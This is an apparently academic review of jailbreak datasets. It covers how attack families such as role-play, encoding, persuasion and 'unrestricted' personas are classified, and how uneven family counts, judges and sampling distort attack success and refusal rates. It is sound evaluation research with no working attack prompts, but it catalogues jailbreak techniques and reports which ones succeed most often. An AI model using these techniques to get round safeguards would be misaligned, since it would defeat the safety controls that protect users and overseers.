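# Attack families in jailbreak data sets and what they do to the results of safety experiments

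## Jailbreak prompts, refusal and the experiments that use them

Developers train chat models to decline requests that their policies forbid, such as requests for help with a crime. A reply in which the model declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak prompt is text that a person or a program has produced to get the model to give the forbidden answer anyway. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these prompts to compare the safety of models, to train filters that catch such prompts, and to study what happens inside a model when it refuses. The collections mix different kinds of prompts, which may include requests framed as fiction and requests written in a cipher, and the proportions differ between collections.

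### The terms, in a harmless example

Suppose a publisher runs a chat model for readers of detective novels and trains it never to give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is in a certain book, and the model declines to answer. That plain question is the *base request*. The reader could then put the question inside a piece of fiction, translate it, write it in a code, or have a second language model reword it repeatedly until the first one answers. Each specific way of changing the request is an *attack method*. Methods that researchers think work in a similar way form an *attack family*, so various kinds of fiction are grouped under role-play and various ciphers under encoding. There is no agreed way to divide methods into families; *JailbreakRadar* (2024), for example, sorts 17 methods into six categories. The *judge* is the person, list of phrases or other model used to decide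 whether a reply gave the ending away.

Real studies follow the same steps with requests that are actually harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, lay them out in order: take a set of forbidden prompts, apply a jailbreak algorithm to them, send the results to a "victim" model, and score what it writes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this in symbols. If *P* is the base request, *τ* the change that the attack makes to it, *L* the model and *J* the judge, then one attempt yields

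$$J(L(\tau(P));\,P) \in \{0,1\},$$

with 1 for success. Leaving the request as it is counts as a special case of *τ*, and gives the baseline.

The judge should compare the reply with the base request, the second *P* in that formula, but some studies give it the altered prompt instead. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried both on the same saved replies to one attack method. Given the altered prompts, a widely used judge model labelled 83 to 94% of the replies harmful, depending on which assistant model had helped to write the attacks. Given the base requests, it labelled 3 to 18% harmful.

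"Family" has several meanings in this literature. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) has a table of model families, such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. A group of related requests, such as several questions about the same crime, can also be called a family. An "attack family" is often a single method. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) are one persuasion method, with a different model writing the text for each. It is safest to use "family" on its own only for attack families.

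### A data set is a table, usually with holes

A jailbreak data set is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each base request and a column for each attack method. Here is one for the publisher's model, which refuses all four base requests when readers make them plainly. "Useless" marks a reply that neither refuses nor reveals anything. A dash means nobody made that prompt.

| Base request | Role-play | Translation | Encoding | Automated rewriting |
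|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending of novel A | reveals | useless | useless | reveals |
| Ending of novel B | refuses | useless | – | refuses |
| Ending of novel C | reveals | – | useless | – |
| Ending of novel D | refuses | – | – | – |

Ten of the sixteen cells are full. The *composition* of the data set, meaning the share of its prompts in each family, is 40% role-play and 20% for each of the other three families.

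The dashes matter because requests differ too. Maybe novel A is so famous that the model lets its ending slip under almost any pressure. Automated rewriting has been tried on A and B only, role-play on all four, so a gap between those two columns could come from the methods or from the novels. With a full table the question does not arise, since every method faces the same requests. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, built one for this reason, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests so that they could tell the effect of the request from the effect of the attack. (They give the total as 10,800 attempts, though 300 times 35 is 10,500. Perhaps the unaltered requests make up a 36th column.)

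At the other extreme is a family in the public data that Tehabsim and colleagues reused. Its 500 prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. Any result for this family might therefore be specific to that request. To find out, the team had to make a second version with 850 different requests and run a jailbreak detector on both. With Llama-2 as the underlying model, the detector caught 11.4% of the original prompts and 11.2% of the new ones. The figures for three other models also hardly changed, so using a single request had little effect on the results in this case.

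### Why success is not 100% minus refusal

In the publisher's table, the model refused three of ten attempts, so the *refusal rate* is 30%. A judge that checks for the murderer's name finds it in three replies, so the *attack success rate* is also 30%. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success would give 70%, but four of those seven replies were useless. The attack success rate is 50% if it is measured per novel rather than per attempt, because the model revealed two of the four endings at least once.

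Both ways of counting go by the same name. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the term suggests a share of attacks, while the published figures are mostly shares of goals, that is, of base requests for which the attacker got what they wanted. Under that definition, more tries mean more success. If each try has an independent chance *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

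Their example is an earlier paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The paper sampled one reply per request for the rival but 392 for its own method, using a scoring model to pick the best. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the 89% is due to the method. An attack success rate means little unless the study states whether it counts attempts or requests, and how many tries each request got.

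The refusal rate also has problems. The judge is usually a list of stock phrases, such as apologies, and a reply that contains none of them counts as a non-refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared such a list with two other judges, using eight attack methods, three open-weight models and 50 harmful requests. One method translates each request into four languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model according to the phrase list, but in 2.7% according to a judge model that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues. Both figures count a combination as a success if any of the four replies qualifies. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model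 took translation to be the task.

The phrase list can also give a lower count than the judge model. For persuasion prompts on the same model, the phrase list gave 46 successes in 50 and the judge model gave 50. So for four requests, every reply contained a refusal phrase, but the judge model still counted a success. The model may have apologised and then complied; Hong and colleagues warn that phrase matching misses harmful replies that open with a disclaimer. The judge model could also be wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check it against. Either way, the number of requests that got a reply without a refusal phrase is not an upper limit on the number of successes.

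Souly and colleagues explain the gap by splitting success into willingness and ability. Their judge model first decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant reply that makes no sense. They also had five people rate each of 1,361 replies, and phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than the people did on that 0-to-1 scale. Part of the reason is that disguising a request can confuse the model. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests, but to only 25% on average after sixteen attack methods had rewritten them. It often failed to understand the disguised requests. A model can have a low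 attack success rate because it is too weak to follow the attack, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the model is safe.

Newer training methods further blur the line between refusal and compliance. OpenAI trained its older models to either comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers reasons and alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider trend away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives. A safe-completion is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so a study that sorts replies only into "refused" and "complied" cannot classify it correctly.

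Researchers also measure refusal rates on harmless prompts, where a high rate is a fault. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) cite a test question about stabbing a balloon to make it pop. A model that declines to answer is over-refusing, and a defence can achieve a low attack success rate by making the model over-refuse constantly.

### Three kinds of experiment

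Much of the work with jailbreak data sets compares models, or compares one model with and without a defence. Hong and colleagues write each such measurement as a tuple ⟨*M*, *A*, *D*, *S*, *J*⟩ of model, attack, defence, data set and judge. Two results are comparable only if everything except the part under test matches, including the settings. Their study covers 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges on a sample of 100 harmful requests. That sample size is typical, as the common data sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts according to Beyer and colleagues. They calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and even that assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

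Other researchers train a detector, a program that gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold as jailbreaks before the model's reply reaches anyone. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on harmless prompts so that the detector wrongly flags no more than 5% of them, or 1% in a stricter version, and then count how many attack prompts it catches. To test whether a detector can catch attacks unlike those in its training data, researchers can use a *held-out family*, which is kept out of that data and used only for testing.

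A detection rate can be computed without reading the model's replies, so it doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. A detector gets full credit for flagging a prompt that the model would have refused anyway. Tehabsim and colleagues are careful to distinguish the two. They checked by hand 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as successful attacks, and only three contained harm that someone could act on.

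The remaining kind of experiment looks at refusal inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers. These numbers are its *internal activations*. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so the difference between two lists is an arrow in that space. Arditi and colleagues feed a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, record the activations at the tokens just after each instruction ends, average each group, and subtract:

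$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one vector for each layer and token position, and researchers keep the one that does best on a small validation set. That vector is the *refusal direction*. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. They can also add it to the activations of a harmless request to see whether the model starts to refuse, or remove it from those of a harmful request to see whether the model stops refusing. Kirch and colleagues use a related tool, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict from a prompt's activations whether the jailbreak will succeed.

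Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from plain requests. When a study averages activations over jailbreak prompts instead, the family with the most prompts has the most weight in the average, just as it does in a success rate or a detection rate. Suppose the publisher updates its model and tests it on a new collection of prompts, 80% of them role-play, up from 40% in the old collection. If the attack success rate goes up, the increase could come from a change in the model's behaviour or from the different mix of attacks.

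## How jailbreak prompts are sorted into families, and why the counts are uneven

The publisher's finding that role-play had grown from 40% to 80% of its prompts depended on how somebody had classified them, and which prompts count as role-play isn't always obvious. If a prompt asks the model to play a retired detective who writes only in cipher, one researcher might label it role-play, another encoding, and a third both, in which case the shares would add up to more than 100%. Two teams can therefore report different compositions for the same prompts before either has measured a success rate.

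### What researchers base the families on

One way to sort attacks is by the weakness they exploit. Wei and colleagues proposed two such weaknesses in 2023, and later schemes build on them. *Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, so a prompt can set one goal against the other, for example by ordering the model not to refuse. *Mismatched generalization* arises because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. For example, a model may be able to read an encoded request without having learned to refuse requests in that form. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both classes and adds one for attacks that exploit a lack of robustness and another for attacks that mix techniques from at least two of the other classes.

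These classes suggest why an attack might work, which a plain list of tricks doesn't. They are awkward to use as labels for prompts, though, because they describe weaknesses in the model. Whether a cipher is unfamiliar depends on what the developer put into the model's safety training, which outsiders rarely know. If the developer adds ciphers to the training data, the same prompt no longer belongs in its class.

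Other researchers sort prompts by how they were produced. The conference version of *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods on 160 forbidden questions. Its six categories separate, among other things, prompts that people design from prompts that an optimisation program finds. A team that runs the attacks itself can easily record how it produced each prompt, but this is harder to reconstruct for a prompt copied from a forum. Researchers can also infer little about a prompt's text from how it was produced, since a person and a program can both write role-play.

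Some schemes mix the two principles. Xu, Hu and colleagues, in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (a different survey from the *SoK* by Hong and colleagues), sort 34 published methods into seven types by their "dominant mechanism". Three of the types describe production:

- "logprob" attacks search for a prompt with the help of signals from a model, such as its word probabilities;
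- "LLM" attacks have a second language model write the prompt;
- "template" attacks generate variants of complete prompts that already exist.

The other four describe what the attack does:

- "shuffle" attacks rearrange or break up the text;
- "multi-round" attacks spread over several turns of conversation;
- "strategy" attacks use personas, framing or persuasion;
- "flaw" attacks exploit particular gaps in a model, such as poor handling of some languages.

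A persuasive text written by a language model fits both the "LLM" and "strategy" categories. Xu and colleagues put the best-known method for producing such texts under "strategy".

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) try to sort prompts only by what they do. They merged earlier lists of techniques and adjusted the result to fit conversations they had collected, which gave them seven families. Impersonation gives the model a role or puts the request into a story. Privilege escalation claims that the model is running in a special mode without restrictions. Persuasion uses arguments, authority, emotion or pressure. Cognitive overload buries the request in complicated or distracting tasks. Encoding and obfuscation change the form of the text. Goal conflict gives the model a second aim that clashes with safety. Data poisoning, which elsewhere usually means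 tampering with training data, here means feeding the model false premises or bad examples during the conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues link goal conflict to competing objectives and encoding to mismatched generalization, but they name no such weakness for the other five families.

A benchmark also needs labels that people at different organisations can apply consistently to new prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, designed its scheme for this purpose. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as a tree with four families at the top, and eight categories and 17 mechanisms below them. Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding Abuse changes how the prompt represents the request, through codes,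 special characters or wrappers such as data formats. Overt Carriers use open, ordinary language, through a persona or a command to ignore the rules. Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, for instance a harmless context around a harmful core.

The team first collected attacks from research published between 2015 and 2025 and from lists kept by practitioners. It then drafted a simple tree and tried to place each attack in it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, the team tightened a definition. If that failed, it split or merged branches. It stopped when every attack had exactly one place.

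Maple, Tapwal and colleagues want a prompt's place to depend only on what a reader can observe in it, but one of their splits fits this aim badly. Within Perturbation, they separate edits that somebody made by hand for a single prompt from edits that a program or a long series of trials produced for reuse. Both groups include paraphrases, and an annotator who has only the text may be unable to tell which group a paraphrase belongs to.

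Researchers also choose how finely to divide the tree. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) drew on 932 security studies and has 507 leaves, while MLCommons has 17, partly because it covers only attacks that fit into a single prompt. A typical data set has a few hundred base requests, too few to spread evenly over 507 leaves, so most studies report results for broad families, even when the methods within a family differ greatly.

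### Where the same method ends up

Here are five methods and their places in three of the schemes:

| Attack method | Xu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | Strategy | Persuasion | No family of its own; perhaps Composition & Ordering or Perturbation |
| Encoding in a cipher | Flaw | Encoding & Obfuscation | Encoding Abuse |
| Translation into a rare language | Flaw | Encoding & Obfuscation | Out of scope |
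| Character strings found by search | Logprob | Encoding & Obfuscation, but counted as "Automatic Attacks" | Perturbation |
| "Unrestricted" persona | Strategy | Impersonation and goal conflict | Overt Carriers |

Encoding attacks are the easiest to match across the schemes. Two schemes have a family for them under nearly the same name, though they differ on whether it includes translation. The third puts them in a small group with attacks that use other languages or pictures made of text characters.

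Persuasion is harder to place in the MLCommons scheme. The scheme leaves out "social engineering", but the term there refers to deceiving people, so persuasive text aimed at the model is not clearly excluded. A persuasive rewrite changes the wording of a request and keeps its meaning, as a perturbation does. It also gives the request a respectable-looking reason, which is closer to framing. Researchers could use the labels of Giarrusso and colleagues to test directly whether persuasion works better than encoding, but with the MLCommons families they would first have to pick out the persuasive prompts.

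The placement of search-generated strings can change how a family ranks. Giarrusso and colleagues list these strings in their tree under encoding and obfuscation, but when they counted results, they moved attacks that relied mainly on ready-made strings into a separate group, "Automatic Attacks", which had 12 successes in 51 dialogues. That left encoding and obfuscation with 13 successes in 139, or 9.4%, the lowest rate of the seven families. If no dialogue is in both groups, combining them gives 25 successes in 190, or about 13%, and the family no longer ranks last.

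### The technique and the topic

All of these schemes describe the attack rather than the harm the attacker seeks. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) calls the two "technique" and "intent" and treats them as independent, since a technique can serve many harms and several techniques can serve the same one. For the publisher's model, role-play is a technique, while the genre of the novel is a topic. If all the role-play prompts asked about crime novels and all the cipher prompts asked about ghost stories, the genre could explain a gap between them, just as the fame of novel A could.

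*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate base requests from the attacks applied to them. It uses 24 base requests for each of 11 types of harm, 264 in all, and sends each one to eight open-weight models, both unchanged and after the attacks have altered it. The attack success rate is the share of replies to the altered requests that an automated judge finds in violation of a safety standard, so it counts attempts. Over all topics, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the unchanged requests to 18.65% under attack.

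With attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The starting shares are rough because, with 24 requests and eight models, 1.56% is only three replies out of 192. A data set that tried one family only on violent crime and another only on sexual content would show a large difference in how much they raised the unsafe share, even if the two families worked equally well.

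The choice of base requests also affects these figures. The team tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, preferring prompts that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked requests that were short, clear and easy to transform. This selection leaves room for attacks to produce more unsafe answers, but it also means that the 24 requests on each topic are not a random sample of that topic.

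The rate of unsafe replies also varied widely by technique. Averaged over the eight models, role-play and templates led to unsafe replies in 35.7% of cases, and wrappers and schemas (requests placed inside a structured format) in 32.8%. The rates for encoding and Unicode tricks, direct commands to override the rules, and both categories of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

Those results are for categories, and grouping them into the same tree's four families would hide some of the differences. Wrappers share a family with encoding tricks, and role-play shares one with direct override commands, so each of these two families contains one of the strongest categories and one of the weaker ones. If each category had equal weight, both families would average roughly 22 to 25%.

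The judge's accuracy is also in doubt. On a test set of 859 replies with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as violations and missed 16.4% of the real violations. Its error rate on safe replies must have been lower in the benchmark, because every category there has a reported unsafe share below 37.9%, and a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies could not report a share that low. The test set presumably contained harder replies. But the paper gives no error rates by technique, and a judge that often misjudges text inside a structured format, for example, would distort some columns more than others. For this reason, MLCommons (2026), in its summary of the methodology, recommends checking the judge separately for each attack family.

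### One label or several

MLCommons gives each attack exactly one label, according to its dominant mechanism, so each prompt counts once and the shares of the families add up to 100%. When a prompt combines several techniques and none clearly dominates, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues leave it out of the scheme for now.

That could exclude a lot of what people write. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several labels for each dialogue, and most dialogues received more than one. Their seven families occur 2,296 times in 1,364 dialogues, or about 1.8 families per dialogue if we leave out the 110 in which the participant used no technique. The largest family, impersonation, is present in 51.0% of the dialogues but accounts for only 30% of the family labels. A paper could report either number as the share of role-play in the data.

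Successes are also counted more than once. Participants succeeded in 185 dialogues, but the successes listed for the seven families add up to 311, because a successful dialogue that combined role-play with a goal conflict, for example, counts for both. A family's success rate therefore covers all dialogues that used the technique, usually with others, and can't show how well the technique would have worked alone. Giarrusso and colleagues also counted techniques used in isolation, but these groups are small, and the largest has 51 dialogues.

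Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, use several labels in another way. Their benchmark tests agents, which are models that act through tools such as files, messages and databases. A simulated attacker talks to the agent over many turns and adapts to its answers. In each run the attacker follows one of 22 attack families, so a run belongs to one family. The families themselves carry several tags, on six axes:

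- where the attack comes from, for instance the user or a file that the agent opens;
- what it aims at, such as the agent's memory or its permissions;
- the means that it uses;
- how it unfolds over time;
- the harm that results;
- what the attacker knows.

A family can have more than one tag on an axis. This records mixed attacks without counting any run twice, as long as the study reports totals by family. Totals by mechanism would overlap, as they do in the Italian data.

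Which of these rules is right depends on the purpose. Someone measuring how common a technique is among real attackers needs to know every technique in each prompt, while averaging over families requires groups that do not overlap.

### Whether annotators agree

A family count is reliable only if the prompts are labeled reliably. Researchers usually check this by having two or more people label the same prompts independently and measuring how much their agreement exceeds chance. Little evidence of this kind exists for attack families.

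Maple, Yucel and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 for judging whether replies were unsafe, not for sorting prompts into families. Nine reviewers each read 40 replies. The verdict follows from two ratings, on which their reliability was lower. It was 0.54 for whether a reply treats the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for whether the reply helps someone commit the harm.

MLCommons revised the branches of its tree until every attack in its collection had one place, so the perfect fit to that collection doesn't show how well the tree would work for other attacks. Having independent annotators sort new prompts would test that.

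Giarrusso and colleagues labelled their dialogues by hand and do not report agreement between annotators in the main text of their paper. In a related experiment, they gave GPT-5 the conversations from 91 successful attacks, without the model's last reply, and asked it to name the techniques that were likely to make the attack succeed. On average, GPT-5 found 22% of the families that the human annotators had assigned, and 26% when its instructions included the full taxonomy. For the finer techniques one level down, it found 14% without the taxonomy and 20% with it.

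That is low, but it isn't a measure of human agreement. The humans had labelled the techniques in a dialogue, while GPT-5 had to pick those likely to work, which may be a shorter list. When it wasn't given the taxonomy, GPT-5 also answered in its own words, and the researchers had to match its answers to the nearest label. Still, the result is a reason to have somebody check a sample by hand if a language model labels a large data set from a list of definitions. If some of the labels are wrong, part of the difference in size between families may come from the annotation and not from the attacks.

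### Where the uneven counts come from

The most direct cause of the uneven counts is that people try the attacks they know. Giarrusso and colleagues collected their dialogues in a red-teaming challenge, where participants try to make a model misbehave so that others can study how. In this one, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The organisers divided nine tasks among them, such as getting the model to show bias or reveal a secret word.

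| Family | Dialogues | Share of all 1,364 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| *Automatic attacks* | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
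| *No technique* | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The success rate is the share of dialogues in which the participant achieved the task. Impersonation has seven times as many dialogues as privilege escalation, but the gap has little to do with how well the two worked. Data poisoning had a higher success rate than impersonation but fewer than a third as many dialogues. Automatic attacks succeeded most often but are rare in the table because the students had neither the time nor the computing resources to search for their own character strings.

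The counts are also uneven within families. Role-play in the narrow sense occurs 331 times among the combined attacks, and 240 of those use the same variant, in which the model plays another AI. A result for "impersonation" in this data set therefore largely reflects that variant.

The success rates, which range from 9.4% to 17.2%, are hard to compare. The lowest is based on 13 successes and the highest on 34. If the dialogues were independent, their 95% intervals would be about 5 to 15% and 13 to 23%, which overlap. But the dialogues are not independent, since each student contributed 28 on average. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Getting the model to break an arbitrary rule had a success rate of 48%, so a family's rate would be higher if its users happened to be working on that task.

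Maple, Tapwal and colleagues write that widely publicised styles such as role-play templates tend to dominate informal collections, while less visible techniques remain rare. They base this on earlier surveys rather than their own count, but the Italian challenge shows the same pattern.

Researchers also publish more methods of some types than of others. Of the 34 in the survey by Xu and colleagues, roughly two thirds belong to three types: logprob, strategy and LLM. The flaw type, which includes ciphers and rare languages, has three methods, and the template type has one. Xu and colleagues think the three types dominate because they are effective, general and easy to carry out. That may be right, but a list of publications isn't enough evidence for it, because researchers also tend to improve on methods whose code is already available. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that includes every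 published method will contain many methods of some types and very few of others.

The counts are also uneven because some methods can produce more prompts than others. Xu and colleagues grade each method by whether it yields fewer than 10, between 10 and 100, or more than 100 variants of a single base request. All the methods of the "LLM" type get the top grade, while the cipher method and the classic "unrestricted" persona get the lowest. If the publisher saves every prompt that its tools generate for one novel, automated rewriting might add 150 prompts to the data set and the cipher five. Automated rewriting would then make up nearly all of the data set, even though the publisher had used each method once.

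Some attacks can't be applied in every scenario. *BLINDSPOT* has 22 attack families and 35 scenarios in seven domains, including finance and software operations, which could in principle give 770 pairs of family and scenario. Asif and colleagues run a pair only if the scenario provides what the attack needs. An attack through a manipulated file requires an agent that opens files, and an attack that exploits an expired permission requires a scenario with permissions. A family with few requirements can therefore appear in more scenarios than a family with many. In the earlier table, the excluded pairs would be dashes that more work couldn't fill, because the missing prompts would make no sense.

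Asif and colleagues probably balanced the *BLINDSPOT* collection by outcome, either by selecting runs or by adding more of the rare kinds, which could also make its family counts uneven. The collection holds more than 2,500 runs, with over 500 for each of five outcomes. One outcome is "indeterminate", meaning that a tool or the simulation failed. If the total is close to 2,500, about a fifth of the runs are indeterminate, but the rate was only 2 to 5% for the 13 models they evaluated. If the collection was balanced by outcome, a family's share of it also depends on which outcomes that family tends to lead to, and the share of unsafe runs is not an attack success rate.

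When researchers merge several sources, they inherit all of these habits, and the largest source has the most influence. The same method can also appear under different names. The data of Tehabsim and colleagues has three persuasion families, for example, so one method counts three times in an average over families. For its collection of attacks, MLCommons searched four literature databases and added curated lists from practitioners. It also includes any attack that the press or the security community has widely taken up. It records these additions separately so that other researchers can see what they contribute.

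The published MLCommons tree gives a prevalence figure for each mechanism. The figure is based on this collection of evidence, so it measures how much attention researchers and practitioners have paid to a mechanism, which could differ a lot from how often users of a real chat model try it. Even a pool of 932 studies has gaps, with data for only 401 of the 507 leaves that Iyer and colleagues list. The other 106 came from reasoning about what an attacker might do.

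### Deciding the counts in advance

A team that generates its own prompts can avoid much of the unevenness by applying every method to every request, as Kirch and colleagues did. To even out a collection of prompts from the internet, a team has to discard some or write the missing ones.

The MLCommons benchmark has nearly equal counts for its attacks. The team implemented 12 and dropped one from the results because the judge could not assess the replies properly. Each of the remaining 11 accounts for roughly one eleventh of a model's replies to attacks. When an attack failed to produce a valid prompt, the team substituted another from the same category, which kept the category's count the same but changed the counts for the individual attacks.

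The categories have unequal weight in the overall figure of 18.65%, even though the attacks have equal counts. The dropped attack was the only one in its category, which leaves 11 attacks in seven categories. Since 11 doesn't divide evenly by seven, at least one category must have more attacks than another. Outsiders can't work out the weights because the exact list of attacks is secret, to stop developers from training against it.

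Even with a balanced table, researchers still have to choose the settings for each attack. For every method, the MLCommons team tried several documented configurations on about 15 separate requests and three models, and kept the ones with the highest success rate. The results therefore describe versions of each method that were strong against those three models. One of the three, a small Qwen model, is also among the eight models tested in the benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues acknowledge that its result may therefore look worse than it should.

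Balance within one release does not make two releases comparable. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, base requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

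## How uneven family counts create, hide or reverse an effect

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how far a change in composition alone can move a success rate. The same arithmetic applies when researchers divide a single data set into two groups, such as long and short prompts.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Suppose a data set has $n$ prompts, each in exactly one family. If family $f$ has $n_f$ prompts and a success rate of $r_f$, it contributes $n_f r_f$ successes. Adding these up and dividing by the number of prompts gives the *pooled rate*:

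$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f n_f r_f = \sum_f w_f r_f, \qquad w_f = \frac{n_f}{n}.$$

So the pooled rate is an average of the family rates, and the weights $w_f$ are the composition of the data set.

In the publisher's original table, the model gave the ending away in half of the role-play attempts, half of the automated rewriting attempts and none of the attempts from the other two families. Role-play made up 40% of the prompts and rewriting 20%, so the pooled rate was 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. If role-play made up 80% of the prompts and the other three families shared the rest equally, the same model would score about 43%, and the publisher might attribute the increase to an update that had no effect.

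The formula works for any measure that counts every prompt once, including refusal rates and average scores. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that it doesn't work for several common machine learning metrics. Accuracy is a plain average over samples, but a detector's precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, so its denominator depends on how many prompts the detector flags.

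### Splitting a difference into two parts

Now take two groups of prompts, A and B, each with its own weights and rates. Family $f$ contributes $w_f^A r_f^A - w_f^B r_f^B$ to the difference between the pooled rates. Rearranging that expression gives

$$R^A - R^B = \underbrace{\sum_f \frac{w_f^A + w_f^B}{2}\,(r_f^A - r_f^B)}_{\text{within families}} + \underbrace{\sum_f \frac{r_f^A + r_f^B}{2}\,(w_f^A - w_f^B)}_{\text{composition}}.$$

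This decomposition is named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. The within-family part multiplies each family's difference in rates by its mean weight, and the composition part multiplies each family's difference in weights by its mean rate. The two parts add up to the original difference because the mixed terms cancel when you multiply out the brackets.

The composition part is zero if both groups have the same mix of families or if all families have the same rate. So two models that answer the same prompts can't differ because of composition, however uneven the data set is, as long as the researchers score every reply.

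With only two families, the composition part is the gap between their mean rates times the difference in one family's share between the data sets. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, the unsafe shares for the strongest and weakest attack categories were 23.7 points apart. Moving 10% of a data set's prompts from the weakest category to the strongest would therefore raise its pooled rate by about 2.4 points. Moving 32% would raise it by about as much as the attacks raised the unsafe share in that benchmark, which was 7.57 points.

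The same formula applies to other groupings, and in MLCommons the mix of models seems to have mattered a lot. Maple, Yucel and colleagues report that attacks raised the unsafe share by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. The overall figure is 7.57, so the five large models must average about −0.5. The team aimed for five models of each size, but two of the ten it selected became unavailable when the hosting service changed its catalogue. If both were small and behaved like the other three, the overall figure would have been about 10 points. The 21 points for small models is close to the 19.8 points in version 0.5, so much of the apparent drop between versions may come from the large models in the new panel, but the other changes make it impossible to say how much.

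### Long and short prompts

An invented data set has 400 role-play prompts and 400 encoded prompts. The stories in role-play prompts add length, so 320 of the role-play prompts are long, compared with only 80 of the encoded ones. The model refuses 40% of the role-play prompts and 80% of the encoded prompts, whatever their length.

| | Long prompts | Refused | Short prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
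| Role-play | 320 | 40% | 80 | 40% |
| Encoding | 80 | 80% | 320 | 80% |
| All | 400 | 48% | 400 | 72% |

Prompt length makes no difference to refusal within either family. In the bottom row, the model refuses long prompts 24 points less often only because 80% of them are role-play, compared with 20% of the short ones. A researcher who saw only that row might conclude that length weakens refusal. The within-family part of the difference is zero, and the composition part is (40 − 80) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −24 points.

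Now suppose that length raises the refusal rate by 5 points in each family. The model then refuses 45% of the long role-play prompts and 85% of the long encoded ones. The pooled rate for long prompts rises to 53%, which is still 19 points below the rate for short prompts, so length appears to lower refusal overall even though it raises it in both families. The effect within families contributes +5 points to the pooled difference, and composition contributes −24. Even if the effect were 20 points, with the model refusing every long encoded prompt, the pooled difference would be −4 points.

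Uneven counts can also hide an effect completely, even when the imbalance is mild. If the 5-point effect stays the same but 225 of the 400 long prompts and 175 of the 400 short ones are role-play, both pooled refusal rates are 62.5%, and length seems to have no effect. Few readers would notice in a table of counts that role-play makes up 56% of the long prompts and 44% of the short ones.

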